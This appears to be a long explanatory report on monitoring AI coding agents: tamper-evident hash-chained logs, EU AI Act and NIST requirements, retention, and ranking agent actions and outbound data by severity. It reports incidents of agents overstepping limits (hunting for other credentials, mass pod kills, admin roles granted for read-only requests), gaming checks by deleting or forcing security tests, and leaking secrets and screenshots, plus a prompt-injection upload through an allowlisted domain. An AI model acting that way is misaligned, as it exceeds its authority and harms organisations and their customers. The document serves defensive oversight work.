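Suppose somebody changes record 2 from "blocked" to "allowed". An auditor who recomputes H(7c1e, "Decision: allowed") will get, say, 35f2 instead of the stored 91ab. If the forger replaces 91ab with 35f2, record 2 passes the check but record 3 fails, because its hash was computed from 91ab. The forger therefore has to recompute every hash from the edited record onwards.

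Anyone who can write to the whole file can forge a consistent chain, because the hash function is public. The forged chain will end in a value other than e40d, but to detect this, the auditor needs a copy of e40d stored where the forger can't reach it.

Deleting the end of the log is even easier because it requires no recomputing. If somebody removes record 3 and its hash, records 1 and 2 still form a valid chain. The outside copy of e40d again reveals the deletion, because the log no longer contains a record with that hash.

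Keeping copies of a hash doesn't help detect an action that was never logged. If the agent had copied the script to a third place without leaving a record, all three hashes would still be correct. Only a comparison with an independent log could reveal the missing action.

The outside copy also protects only records made before it. If the system sends out the latest hash every five minutes, somebody could rewrite or delete up to the last five minutes of records without detection. Shortening the interval takes very little storage, since a 32-byte hash every five minutes uses only about 9 KB a day. Storing a hash with every record adds about 19 MB a day for the 500-developer company in the earlier storage estimate, or roughly 3% of its metadata.

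The copies can go to a computer where the agent's credentials don't work, or to a transparency log, an append-only register that outsiders can check. Surapani and colleagues recommend combining append-only storage, hash chaining and these outside copies, because otherwise an attacker who takes over an agent could erase the evidence.

When many agents run at once, keeping a separate hash chain for each session is simplest. But someone could then delete a whole session along with its chain, and every remaining chain would still be valid. The outside copy should therefore list every session with the latest hash in its chain.

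Some systems also have each agent sign its records with a private key. According to Surapani and colleagues, a signature can show that the holder of the key produced the record, but not that a person intended the action, because the agent chose that action while interpreting a broader request. A signed record of Osei's request to share a script with the data team would not show that Osei wanted it on a public website. More cryptography would not change this, so Surapani and colleagues suggest asking a person to approve consequential actions or proving formally that an action falls within the original instruction.

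### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires AI systems classed as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring by the company that made it and the organisation using it. The article lists minimum fields, such as the start and end time of each use, only for certain biometric identification systems. It does not mention hash chains or any other protection against tampering.

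Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or have them developed, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems, as AAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* notes.

None of these duties applies yet. According to the National Law Review, the amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026 and postponed many of the high-risk obligations. The current dates are:

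| Type of high-risk system | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in areas listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and law enforcement | December 2, 2027 (previously August 2, 2026) |
| Systems in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery | August 2, 2028 |

An ordinary coding agent is probably outside these rules, because classification depends on a system's intended use and writing software is not in itself a listed use. The same agent could well be covered if a company set it up to rank job applicants. Even in a listed area, Surapani and colleagues explain, a system may be exempt if it performs a narrow procedural task or preparatory work and does not materially influence the decision. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the European Commission's guidelines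 on classification were still in draft in July 2026, so borderline cases remain uncertain.

It is also unclear how much a covered organisation would have to record. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who delegated what or who was supposed to check. This is researchers' reading of the law, and regulators may require less. But a record of who delegated and who approved is useful to investigators whether or not the law requires it.

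### NIST's unfinished guidance

In the United States, NIST has started work on agent identity and logging but has not finished a standard for either. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project with five areas of interest, including logging that would link each action to the identity of the agent that took it. They asked the public how agents could log their actions and intent "in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner". Surapani and colleagues overstate this when they describe the paper as calling for tamper-resistant logs.

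The project's current page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists it as soliciting comments, though the centre has released a summary of those it received. (US agencies now use "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of "AI" under an executive order of September 2026.) The centre plans to produce a practice guide with working examples built from commercial products. The first phase will focus on agents inside companies and exclude unknown agents from elsewhere.

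NIST is also adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists single-agent and multi-agent systems among the proposed uses, but the downloadable draft covers predictive AI. A company that wants tamper-resistant agent logs today will have to design them itself from general security practice.

### How long to keep the records

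The main reason to keep records for a long time is that some incidents come to light only months later. The main drawback, as Surapani and colleagues note, is that a complete log is a valuable target. According to NIST, people often leave access keys unprotected in logs. If those keys never expire, someone who steals a year-old log may still be able to use them to get into a company's systems. Short-lived credentials reduce this risk without requiring the company to delete its logs sooner.

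Metadata and content can have different retention limits. The 500-developer company would need about 650 GB to keep a year of both. Keeping metadata for a year but content for only three months would take about 275 GB. That saves only 375 GB, but a thief would get three months of prompts, files and outputs instead of twelve. But an investigator looking into an incident more than three months old would know which commands ran and perhaps not what the agent had read beforehand.

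Three months is only an example, and any content that is part of a high-risk system's required logs would have to be kept for at least six months. Any company also needs a way to suspend deletion for sessions under investigation. Data protection law can give the company reason to keep less, because it needs a lawful basis for holding personal data and people can ask to see what it holds about them.

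Deletion can conflict with hash chaining. If the chain includes the full text of a prompt, an auditor can no longer check that record after the company deletes the prompt. The company can avoid this by storing the content separately and putting only a hash of it in the chained record. It should compute that hash from the content plus a long random value and store the random value with the content. After it deletes both, the chain remains valid, and nobody can recover the content by guessing it and comparing hashes.

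## Ranking actions by cost and code change

The cost of an agent's action can mean what the agent spends, the damage the action could do, or the time a person needs to review it. An action often ranks high on one of these measures and low on another. For example, an agent can delete a customer database for a few cents, or spend $200 overnight writing harmless documentation.

### Three meanings of cost

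| Meaning | How to measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Tokens, rented computing, purchases | Measures what the agent used, whatever it changed |
| Damage | An estimate of how serious, widespread and permanent the harm could be | Someone has to judge it, often without all the facts |
| Reviewer's time | Minutes from opening a record to deciding on it | Varies with the reviewer and with what the record contains |

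Spending is the easiest cost to count, since model providers bill by the token (a short word or part of one), and rented servers and purchases appear on other bills. If an agent buys a yearly subscription that nobody asked for, the price is damage as well as spending, so it matters whether the user authorised the purchase and whether the seller will cancel it.

The computing time lost when a job fails halfway can be priced, but a leaked customer list is hard to price, so a severity scale is usually more practical. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for heads of security, recommends asking what actions an agent can take, on whose behalf, and how far the damage could spread (the "blast radius"). The guide applies these questions to a whole deployment before launch, but they also work for single actions.

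The time between a reviewer opening and closing an alert is a better measure of review time than how long the action waited for a permission decision. Claude Code's traces can show that wait, as Anthropic documents, but it includes any time the person was away from the screen. At an assumed $90 an hour, ten minutes of review costs $15, so a team that spends that long on every $5 overrun will spend more on reviewing than it could save.

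### Why spending is a weak sign of damage

Every request repeats the conversation so far, so deleting a file late in a long session costs more than deleting the same file at the start. At JetBrains, which makes programming tools, the median call to a coding agent's model sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received.

*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) matched the token use of 404 JetBrains engineers to their commits (saved sets of code changes) over five weeks. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, spending at the 90th percentile was 39 to 240 times spending at the 10th. When an engineer spent twice their usual amount in a week, they made only about 10% more commits. About 13% of the weeks in which engineers used agents had no commits. In a separate company survey, most technical staff reported using agents for research, planning and other work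 besides coding.

The study measured output rather than harm, so it doesn't test whether expensive sessions are more dangerous. But if spending barely correlates with how much code an engineer commits, reviewers probably can't use it to tell whether one of those commits removed a security check.

Cost also varies a lot between repeated runs of the same task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang et al., 2026) tested eight models on 500 programming problems, with four runs per problem. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and some runs of the same problem differed by a factor of 30. An alert that fires when a run costs twice as much as the previous one would therefore flag a lot of normal work.

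Adjusting for difficulty is of limited help. Of the problems that experts thought a developer could fix in under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. Asking the agent to estimate its token use beforehand is not much better, since the models' predictions correlated with their actual use at 0.39 at best and were consistently too low.

Spending also depends on the model. On the same problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used an average of over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5. At JetBrains, a newly released model accounted for 45% of all spending within two weeks. Spending thresholds have to be set for each model, or they will fire whenever a team upgrades.

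Spending is still somewhat useful as a secondary signal. Bai and colleagues found that the more expensive runs of a problem involved far more repeated viewing and editing of the same files, while accuracy levelled off. High spending can therefore mean that an agent is stuck. A stuck agent wastes money and may start looking for a way around the obstacle. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. That search is dangerous, so a reviewer should rank it highly even if the session has cost almost nothing.

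Companies also have budget reasons to watch spending. Agarwal and colleagues cite press reports that Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. That problem belongs with whoever manages the budget, and sending it to the security reviewers would waste their time.

### Severity and explicit request

To compare sessions by harm, Anthropic had a model grade them on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured the severity of the harm:

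- A score of 0 means a fully reversible action confined to the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file.
- A score of 7 means harm at production level, such as deleting rows from a production database (the live one that customers depend on).
- A score of 10 means irreversible harm to the whole company, such as leaking all its source code.

The second scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Without it, a system that ranks by severity would treat an engineer's deliberate deletion of an obsolete production table the same as an agent's mistaken deletion of a current one.

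Anthropic applied the scales to Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. About 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. The share was also higher for manual sessions at every other severity level tested. A person had presumably approved some of the harmful actions in the manual sessions when prompted, which is a good reason to distinguish approving an action from requesting it.

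Anthropic's safety pipeline had already flagged every session in the sample, and all of them came from accounts that had opted in to the use of their data, so the 6.3% figure is not the rate of serious harm across all manual sessions. Selection can also distort the comparison between the two modes. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, of which 63 were seriously harmful. If the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the seriously harmful shares of flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally safe.

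The users weren't assigned to a mode at random either. In March, Anthropic had said auto mode doesn't replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. People who followed that advice would have used manual mode for production work, where an error is more likely to score 7. But auto mode sessions may run longer, which gives them more chances to go wrong. Anthropic also doesn't report how many sessions it graded, so it's hard to tell how much of the gap could be chance. Chance could easily explain the gap if each group had 100 sessions, but almost certainly not if each had 1,000.

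The grader can also make mistakes, and its scores on the second scale are probably less reliable than those on the first. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its auto mode classifier had let through, the classifier had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a proposed set of changes for others to review) as permission to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. A model that grades sessions afterwards could make the same mistake and score the action as requested.

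Severity is also open to dispute, particularly in the wide gap between 0 and 7. OpenAI's reviewer agent denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases involving remote code, stolen secrets or uploads. When Trębacz and colleagues added the remaining categories, including destructive deletions and data tampering, the figure fell to 90.2%. Most of the additional cases the reviewer allowed were ones it rated as not serious enough to deny, and the researchers often agreed.

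A team can check its grader by having it score the same case several times. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, did this with the classifier in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. If the classifier allowed a case six times and blocked it four times, the policy or prompt was usually too vague. For a severity scale, the team would fix this by writing more anchors between 0 and 7, using incidents it remembers.

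An earlier analysis shows why each action needs its own score. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) had Claude rate 998,481 tool calls from its public API for risk and autonomy, each from 1 to 10, and averaged the ratings over groups of similar calls. Deploying fixes to production web applications averaged only 3.6 for risk. Most deployments are harmless, so a team that scored them all at the group average would rank a disastrous one no higher than the rest. Anthropic also couldn't tell which actions were simulated. Calls that traded cryptocurrency averaged 2.2 for risk, but nobody could confirm that any trades took place.

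The same analysis found that 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible. For a company whose agents take 200,000 actions a day, that would be 1,600 a day, which is too many for a small team to read. Most of them would probably be minor, since Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer. Irreversibility is useful for ranking only when combined with severity.

### How far a request should lower the rank

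Claude Code's classifier considers both severity and explicit request. According to Anthropic's documentation, it applies four kinds of rule in order: hard denials, soft denials, exceptions and explicit intent. Hard denials block an action whatever the user wants. Soft denials block destructive actions unless an exception or the user's explicit intent overrides them. Intent counts only if the user's message describes the exact action, so "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. Similarly, OpenAI's Codex reviewer can approve a high-risk action only with enough authorisation from the user.

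An audit can borrow this scheme, but it should keep severe actions that the user requested in the queue, ranked just behind severe actions that nobody requested. The user may have misunderstood the consequences or lacked the authority to ask. In the exercise where a researcher tricked an employee into running a malicious prompt, the employee's request explicitly asked for the credentials to be stolen.

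### What changed, where it landed, and whether it can be undone

Code changes need their own criteria because the usual measure, the number of lines changed, has very little to do with risk. Better criteria are what the agent changed, where the change takes effect, and whether somebody can reverse both the change and its consequences. The ranks below are judgements based largely on what Claude Code blocks by default.

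| Change | When it takes effect | What can be undone | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary source file | When someone runs or merges it | Nearly everything, if the old version was committed | Low |
| Ordinary test | Next test run | Nearly everything | Low |
| Test that guards a security feature | Next test run | The test, but not the effects of a flaw that got past it | High |
| New dependency | On installation | The installation, but not what the package's code did | Medium |
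| Build or deployment setting | Next build or release | The setting, but not the leak of a secret | High |
| Access rule | Immediately | The rule, but not what somebody did with the access | High |
| Logging setting | Immediately | The setting, but not the missing records | High |
| Direct push to the main branch | Immediately for the team, and for customers if it triggers a release | The code, if nobody has released it | Medium, or high if it triggers a release |
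| Deleted or rewritten history | Immediately | Only what survives in another copy | High |
| Production database | Immediately | Whatever the last backup contains | Highest |

Several of these categories, such as tests, contain both routine and dangerous changes. Willison published some of auto mode's default rules in March 2026, and they explicitly allowed hardcoded test cases. But Anthropic's current rules block an agent from deleting tests of login, access control or similar security behaviour, or forcing them to pass. An agent may do this only to get a failing test suite to succeed, but the next person to break that feature will then get no warning.

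Claude Code lets an agent install any dependency (an outside package that a project relies on) that the project already lists. Reviewers should compare the current list with the one from the start of the session, so that a package the agent has just added counts as new. A change to where packages come from should rank higher than a new package, because it affects every later installation. Claude Code blocks an agent from bypassing a company's internal package registry if Claude Code has information that the registry exists.

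Build and deployment settings are risky because they run later, usually on a machine that holds secrets. Claude Code blocks a commit or push that would make an automated build send a secret to a new destination, on any branch and even if the push doesn't start the build. To clear the block, the user has to name what the change will do when it runs, and approving the commit alone isn't enough. A setting that makes a release publish more than it did before gets the same treatment. (Publishing code outside the company is also a form of communication, with risks of its own.)

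An agent's changes to access rules and logging settings are easy to underrate because nothing breaks right away, but they make later harm possible or harder to detect. OpenAI includes "broad or persistent security weakening" among the actions its reviewer should block. Persistence is a useful criterion because an exception saved in a settings file is much more serious than the same exception made for one command.

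Git, the usual version control system, can reliably restore only committed work. A command such as `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted changes, can therefore erase a day's work, though it is harmless if everything has been committed. For this reason, Claude Code checks the state of the project before running such a command and passes the result to the classifier. An audit trail should store that result with the attempted command, since nobody can reconstruct it afterwards.

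It is often hard to tell which databases and servers are in production. By default, Claude Code treats any host with "prod" in its name as sensitive. This flags a test copy called `prod-copy` and misses a live database called `atlas`, so Anthropic lets administrators list the real production targets. The reviewers' ranking rules should use the same list.

Sometimes the record doesn't show what a command would affect. If an agent tries to force-delete a folder whose name is held in a variable, and the conversation doesn't include the variable's value, the classifier can't determine whether the target is a temporary folder or the whole project. Claude Code blocks the command until the agent writes out the path or the user names it. Cursor's classifier can open a script before deciding whether the agent may run it. A ranking system should treat an unknown target as serious until someone identifies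 it.

### Why edits inside the project skip the classifier

Anthropic exempts most edits inside the project from auto mode's classifier because people can inspect them through version control and because a classifier call for each edit would slow down routine coding. The exemption is sensible, since edits are among a coding agent's most common actions and almost all are easy to reverse.

But it means nobody has checked the code when the agent writes it. If an agent introduces a security flaw, copies a password into a source file or quietly removes an error check, code review is the main place to catch it, though auto mode checks a commit or push for some problems, such as secrets. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) warns that agents quickly produce more code than people can thoroughly review, and proposes automated review as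 an additional check. A reviewer who can't read everything should start with the high-ranking categories in the table above.

The arrangement also assumes that an edit does nothing until somebody reviews it, but the agent may run the project's tests straight after an edit, which runs the edited code. Administrators concerned about this can send every shell command to the classifier, including ones that an existing rule would allow, though this adds some delay.

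Some files, such as shell startup files, package manager settings and scripts that run at each commit, take effect as soon as another program reads them. Claude Code lists these as protected paths, along with its own settings and the folder where Git stores a project's history. In auto mode, an edit to a protected path goes to the classifier even if a user's rule allows it. The list is a useful starting point for an audit because it identifies the few edits inside a project that a reviewer should see soon after they happen.

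Pushing directly to the main branch can bypass review. In March 2026, Anthropic listed this as an action that auto mode blocked. Its current rules allow an agent to push to any branch of the repository it is working in, including main, unless the branch's name suggests that it triggers a release or publication. The classifier still checks what the push contains. But the rules also block an agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved, so an agent may push unreviewed code directly to the main branch but may not merge it through a pull request.

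Anthropic notes that the code server's branch protection still applies. A team that relies on code review should turn it on, because the server then rejects an unreviewed push however the agent writes the command. Without branch protection, a direct push to the main branch should rank at least medium, because it may be the last chance for anyone to review the change.

### The pods and the billing role

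Two incidents at Anthropic illustrate these criteria. In the first, an agent in a long-running session tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods, which are groups of programs that a computing cluster runs together. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

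The commands would have cost almost nothing to issue but could have done a lot of damage. If 300 GPUs had run for eight hours since the last saved checkpoint, the lost computing would have been worth $7,200 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, and the researchers would also have lost a day. Anthropic doesn't say what the user had asked for, so an outsider can estimate how severe this attempt was but not how far it went beyond the request.

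The number of pods makes this case easy to detect, but another case from the same company involved only one job. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. That job could have belonged to somebody else, so ownership is worth checking as well as quantity. Claude Code allows an agent to delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the session, and blocks changes that reach beyond what the user named. An audit trail can support the same check if it records what each session created.

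In the second incident, a user asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data. The agent chose a role that grants full administrative control of the company's cloud account. Auto mode detected the mismatch.

Granting this role would have deleted nothing and might have changed only a single line. A reviewer who looked only for immediate damage would probably give it a low score. But until someone removed the role, its holder could have read, altered or deleted almost anything in the account. An access change should be ranked by the worst action it newly permits. A reviewer can also easily compare the role with the request, provided the record contains both the user's words and the role's name.

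### Testing the ranking

Suppose a reviewer receives two changes made by agents. One is 5,000 lines of code, generated from a description of a payment service and saved on a separate branch. The other changes one word in an access rule, from `viewer` to `owner`, and is already in force.

The access rule should rank first, even though the generated code is 5,000 times larger. The rule already affects the whole account, and reversing it won't undo anything its holder has done in the meantime. The code affects nobody until someone merges it, and a developer can remove it with one command.

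The time needed for review supports the same order. Checking the rule might take five minutes, including a look at who now has the role. Reading 5,000 lines at 20 lines a minute would take over four hours. A quicker check is to rerun the generator and compare the output, which should match exactly. The agent wrote or changed any line that differs, so the reviewer should read those lines. Without this check, a large generated file would be a good place to hide a harmful line, so low-ranked actions should still get some review.

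One agent spends $180 working all night to move a test suite to a new framework, as the user asked, and every edit stays on its own branch. Another spends 3 cents dropping a production table that it mistook for a test copy. The deletion scores at least 7 on the severity scale and the overnight run scores about 0, but ranking by spending puts the overnight run ahead by a factor of 6,000. A spending threshold low enough to catch the deletion would also flag nearly every other action the agents took.

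The criteria work less well when the harm is spread over several actions. An agent could weaken a test, add a package and push to the main branch. Each step might look minor, but together they could put an unchecked package into a release. Anthropic's classifier partly addresses this by judging a chain of joined commands as one action. Reviewers can go further by ranking all the actions that followed from one user request as a group, starting from the highest individual score and raising it if the steps depend on each other.

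Reversibility alone can also be misleading. If an agent switches a feature off for every customer and back on a minute later, it has reversed the change, but customers still have a minute of failed orders. A ranking should therefore count the harm done before anyone could have reversed the change. By default, Claude Code blocks agents from changing production feature switches.

The table below lists the resulting signals. The severity threshold of 7 comes from Anthropic's comparison. The other thresholds are starting points that a team should adjust using its own records.

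| Signal | Starting threshold | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Token spending | Above the 99th percentile for the same model and type of task | A large job that the user asked for |
| Repeated edits to one file | Ten edits with no improvement in the test results | A difficult bug |
| Purchase or rented computing | Anything the user didn't request, or any amount over $50 | Renewal of a service the company already uses |
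| Severity of harm | 7 or more, with unrequested actions first | The user gave permission outside the session |
| Number and ownership of things affected | More than the user named, or any that the session didn't create | An agent clearing up its own jobs from an earlier session |
| Size of a code change | None on size alone; read a random sample | Generated code |
| Tests | A deleted or bypassed test that guards a security feature | A developer retiring the feature along with its tests |
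| Dependencies | Any package added during the session, or any new package source | A library the user asked for by name |
| Protected files | Any edit | A developer setting up a new project |
| Build and deployment settings | A secret with a new destination, or a release that publishes more | A planned move to another build service |
| Access rules | Any grant wider than the request | A cloud provider that offers no narrower role |
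| Logging settings | Any reduction in what the system records | An agent silencing repetitive debugging messages |
| Push to the main branch | Any push without human review | A personal project with one developer |
| History | Any force-push or deletion of a shared branch | An agent tidying a branch that only it uses |
| Production database | Any write or structural change that the user didn't name | A test copy with "prod" in its name |

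## Ranking communication with the outside

Actions that send information outside the organisation need their own ranking criterion, because nobody can take data back once someone else has a copy. A company can delete a public post, but visitors and search engines may already have copied it. Replacing a leaked password makes the old one useless, but a company has no such remedy when its customers' home addresses leak.

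The people harmed by an agent's communication with the outside often had no say in whether the company used an agent. They may be customers, or a supplier who receives an order nobody meant to place. Such communication can therefore rank high even if it changes nothing on the company's own systems.

### The trust boundary and the channels across it

The trust boundary separates the systems and recipients an organisation counts as its own from everything outside. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that Claude Code's auto mode classifier initially trusts only the working folder and the remotes (addresses of server copies of the repository) that existed when the session started. The classifier treats any remote the agent adds later as external. Administrators can extend the boundary by describing their code organisations, domains, storage and internal services in plain language.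 This trust covers only sending data, so an agent allowed to copy files to a trusted storage bucket is still not allowed to empty it.

A destination can count as external even if the company owns it. Anyone can read a company's public repositories, so Claude Code treats the text of a pull request there as outbound. Anthropic also points out that a tool hosted by someone else can change its behaviour after a company approves it, so the list of trusted services needs regular review.

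| Channel | What can leave | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Email and chat | Text, attachments, earlier messages quoted below | Every recipient, including the members of a group |
| Uploads | Files | The account and folder that received them, and who can open them |
| Web requests | Anything in the address or body of the request | The full address, with secrets masked, and the amount sent |
| Public code repositories | Code, commit messages, pull request text, screenshots | The repository's address and its visibility at the time |
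| Package publication | Every file in the package | The file list and the registry |
| Outside APIs | Whatever the agent puts in the call | The account that the credential belongs to |
| Other agents | Instructions and files | Which agents could read them, and where those agents can send data |

The address in a web request goes to the site's owner and can contain data. This risk is easy to underrate because most web requests only fetch a page. Claude Code allows read-only requests by default, while the data-leak attempts Anthropic used to test its classifier include credentials embedded in web addresses.

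Messages to other agents can cross the boundary indirectly. After the exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into running a malicious prompt, Anthropic's staff shared the prompt on their internal Slack to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack, so the staff added a distinctive string to the thread to help them notice if an agent picked up the prompt. A reviewer who considered only the human readers would have ranked that message as harmless.

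If the agent's model runs on another company's servers, the connection to it is also an outside channel, because whatever the agent reads is normally sent there. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find a configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the variables stored on the computer and leaked live passwords. A team can flag the reading of secrets, since flagging every request to the model would be useless. It should also group related exposures across sessions, because the assistant repeatedly read entire configuration files across ten sessions. Claude Code blocks an agent from printing a live credential into its transcript.

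### Destination, content, recipient and authorisation

The rank of an action that sends data outside should depend on where the data goes, what it contains, who can read it there, and whether the user authorised the transfer. Data sent to the same destination can reach different readers, since one file-sharing service may hold both a company's own folders and a stranger's.

The ranks below are judgements, partly based on Claude Code's default rules. Reviewers should treat content they can't identify, such as an encrypted archive, as personal data.

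| Content | Colleagues entitled to see it | Outside recipient the user named | Outside recipient nobody named | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already public | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Internal | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Personal data | Medium | High | Highest | Highest |
| Passwords and keys | High | High | Highest | Highest |

Reviewers should rank a message that triggers an action by that action, even if the message's text is harmless. Claude Code, for example, blocks comments that act as commands to other software, such as one that starts a deployment.

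*Environment Steering* (2026), a paper on controlling how data moves through an agent's tools, recommends always restricting where a message can go and never what it contains. If the user's task names a recipient, the agent may send only to that recipient. If the agent has to find the recipient in a document, such as the account number on a bill, the value must come from that document. Scanning the message is more fragile because it blocks legitimate messages that happen to contain a protected value.

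Content scans also miss a lot. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in public copies of a Claude Code settings file. The file stores the exact text of each command a developer has given standing approval, including any password in it. Common scanners look for known key formats, so they mostly miss passwords that are ordinary words. Claude had co-written the commit in 539 of the 1,105 repositories where Apiiro found real secrets exposed.

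A destination check can't detect an agent that sends too much to the right person. If a user asks the agent to send a supplier a delivery schedule and it also attaches the internal price list, the message is a leak even though the recipient is correct. The check also can't help when the address comes from a forged document. A team probably needs both checks, with the destination check as the firmer one.

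Authorisation has to cover the content as well as the recipient. Claude Code blocks commits and public posts that contain material from sensitive local files, such as browser profiles or exported user data, unless the user named both the source and the destination. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier also blocks pushes until the user lifts the ban. But when a conversation grows long, Claude Code condenses it and can lose the message that contained the ban. An audit trail that keeps the original message lets a reviewer find a push that violated the ban.

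A commit's authorship is a weak signal of whether it contains secrets. According to SC Media, the security company GitGuardian found secrets in 3.2% of public commits co-written by Claude Code, compared with 1.5% of commits overall. But the rates for Claude Code and human developers began to converge around September 2025, so the earlier gap is little reason to rank every agent commit higher today.

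### One push, two repositories

Suppose an agent finishes work on the code that calculates a shop's discounts, which contains next season's prices, and runs `git push origin main`. This is routine if `origin` is the company's private repository, but it publishes the prices if `origin` is the company's public repository of sample code. Git keeps the address of `origin` in its settings, so the command alone doesn't show where the code went.

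| What the push contains | To a private repository | To a public repository |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation written for the public | Routine | Routine |
| Unreleased prices | Routine | A leak |
| Customer records or a live password | Still a problem | A serious leak |

The last row follows Anthropic's rule that making a repository private never makes it an acceptable place for secrets or personal data. Too many people and programs can usually read a shared repository.

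Anthropic's August 2026 announcement describes a check on whether the destination of a push or pull request is public, private or trusted. According to its documentation, the classifier treats a repository as private unless the host and name suggest otherwise or it has processed evidence that the repository is public. It doesn't receive command output, so it can't use the result of a visibility lookup. A reviewer's ranking software can do better by querying the code server directly and storing the answer with the push. It should repeat the query later, because making a private repository public usually exposes its earlier commits too.

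In September 2026, it came to light that AI coding agents had leaked internal screenshots, including billing records, from more than 300 organisations (Markovic, 2026, *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*). Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* explains how it happened, based on research by the security company Glow. Developers often attach screenshots to a code change so that reviewers can see its effect. The agents had no direct way to attach images in a private repository, so they put the images in public repositories and linked to them.

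The code went to the right place, so an auditor who checked only the code push would have found nothing wrong. Checking the company's GitHub account would have missed most cases, because in 93% of them the images were in repositories under the developer's own username. In one case, agents turned the method into a reusable instruction and applied it to ticket after ticket, which exposed features months before release. Creating a public repository should therefore rank high, even while the repository is still empty.

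### Codex's network policy and Claude Code's denials

Codex's network policy can allow a destination, block it or ask for approval. OpenAI's published sample configuration allows only a Microsoft sign-in site and OpenAI's subdomains without approval. It also limits web search to OpenAI's stored index, so a search doesn't contact a live site.

According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex commands can't reach any outside destination when the network proxy is on and no rules are set. A rule with an exact name matches only that name, and a block always overrides an allow. But an administrator can allow every public site with a single entry, and then commands can reach all of them except those explicitly blocked.

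OpenAI explains that auto-review also covers browser visits to new sites, but not requests that the policy already allows. The domain rules apply to commands and the programs they start, so a message the agent sends through an email connector (a link to a mail service) may never pass through the proxy. Codex can ask for approval if the connector labels the call as having side effects. If the label is missing, the harness's record of the call may be the only evidence that the agent sent anything.

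Claude Code's classifier judges the whole action, including its destination. In auto mode, sending code or secrets to an outside destination triggers a hard denial. Anthropic says a user who still wants to take the action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The harness would not record a command run in the user's own terminal, so after a hard denial a reviewer should check the network log for the same destination.

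Several other outward actions, including opening a pull request in another organisation's repository, go ahead if the user names the target. Claude Code also blocks an agent from sharing a public paste service link that itself contains the content, unless the user named that service.

Administrators can write their own list of hard denials, but if they leave out the entry that keeps the defaults, they remove the built-in rule against data leaks. Any change to that list should therefore trigger an alert. The classifier also checks network requests from the sandbox, and it reuses an approval for the same host until new content enters the conversation. One recorded decision may cover hundreds of connections, so reviewers should count connections in the proxy's log.

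### A public site and an approved domain

An agent at Anthropic failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A scan of the content alone would have given both attempts the same result, although the audience changed from colleagues to anyone on the internet. In a similar case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent tried to share a script through GitHub's public snippet service to get help with debugging. Auto mode is designed to block this because the user may consider the script confidential.

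The first case suggests moving an agent's action up the queue when it sends something outside after an internal transfer has failed during the same request. Applying this rule requires a record of the failed result as well as the later send.

The upload from Claude Cowork to an attacker's Anthropic account went to a domain on the allowlist of permitted domains. That domain couldn't be removed because Cowork needs Anthropic's service to work. Anthropic had thought of the list as a filter on destinations, but now describes each entry as a "capability grant", because allowing a domain also allows every function an agent can reach there. Here, those functions included uploading files to anyone's account.

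The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's sample configuration, which allows all of OpenAI's subdomains and therefore everything they offer. A company can reduce the risk by recording, for each allowed domain, whether it accepts uploads, whether outsiders can have accounts there, and which account the company's agents should use. A file-sharing service needs a rule about accounts as well as the domain, while a documentation site that accepts no uploads needs little attention.

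Anthropic warns that the log may show only a successful, authorised call. This is true if the log records just the domain and the outcome. The warning is probably too pessimistic if the log also records the receiving account or a keyed hash of the credential, because a reviewer could then search for uploads that didn't use the company's own account. As with Cowork's second proxy, the record has to come from the agent's side of the connection.

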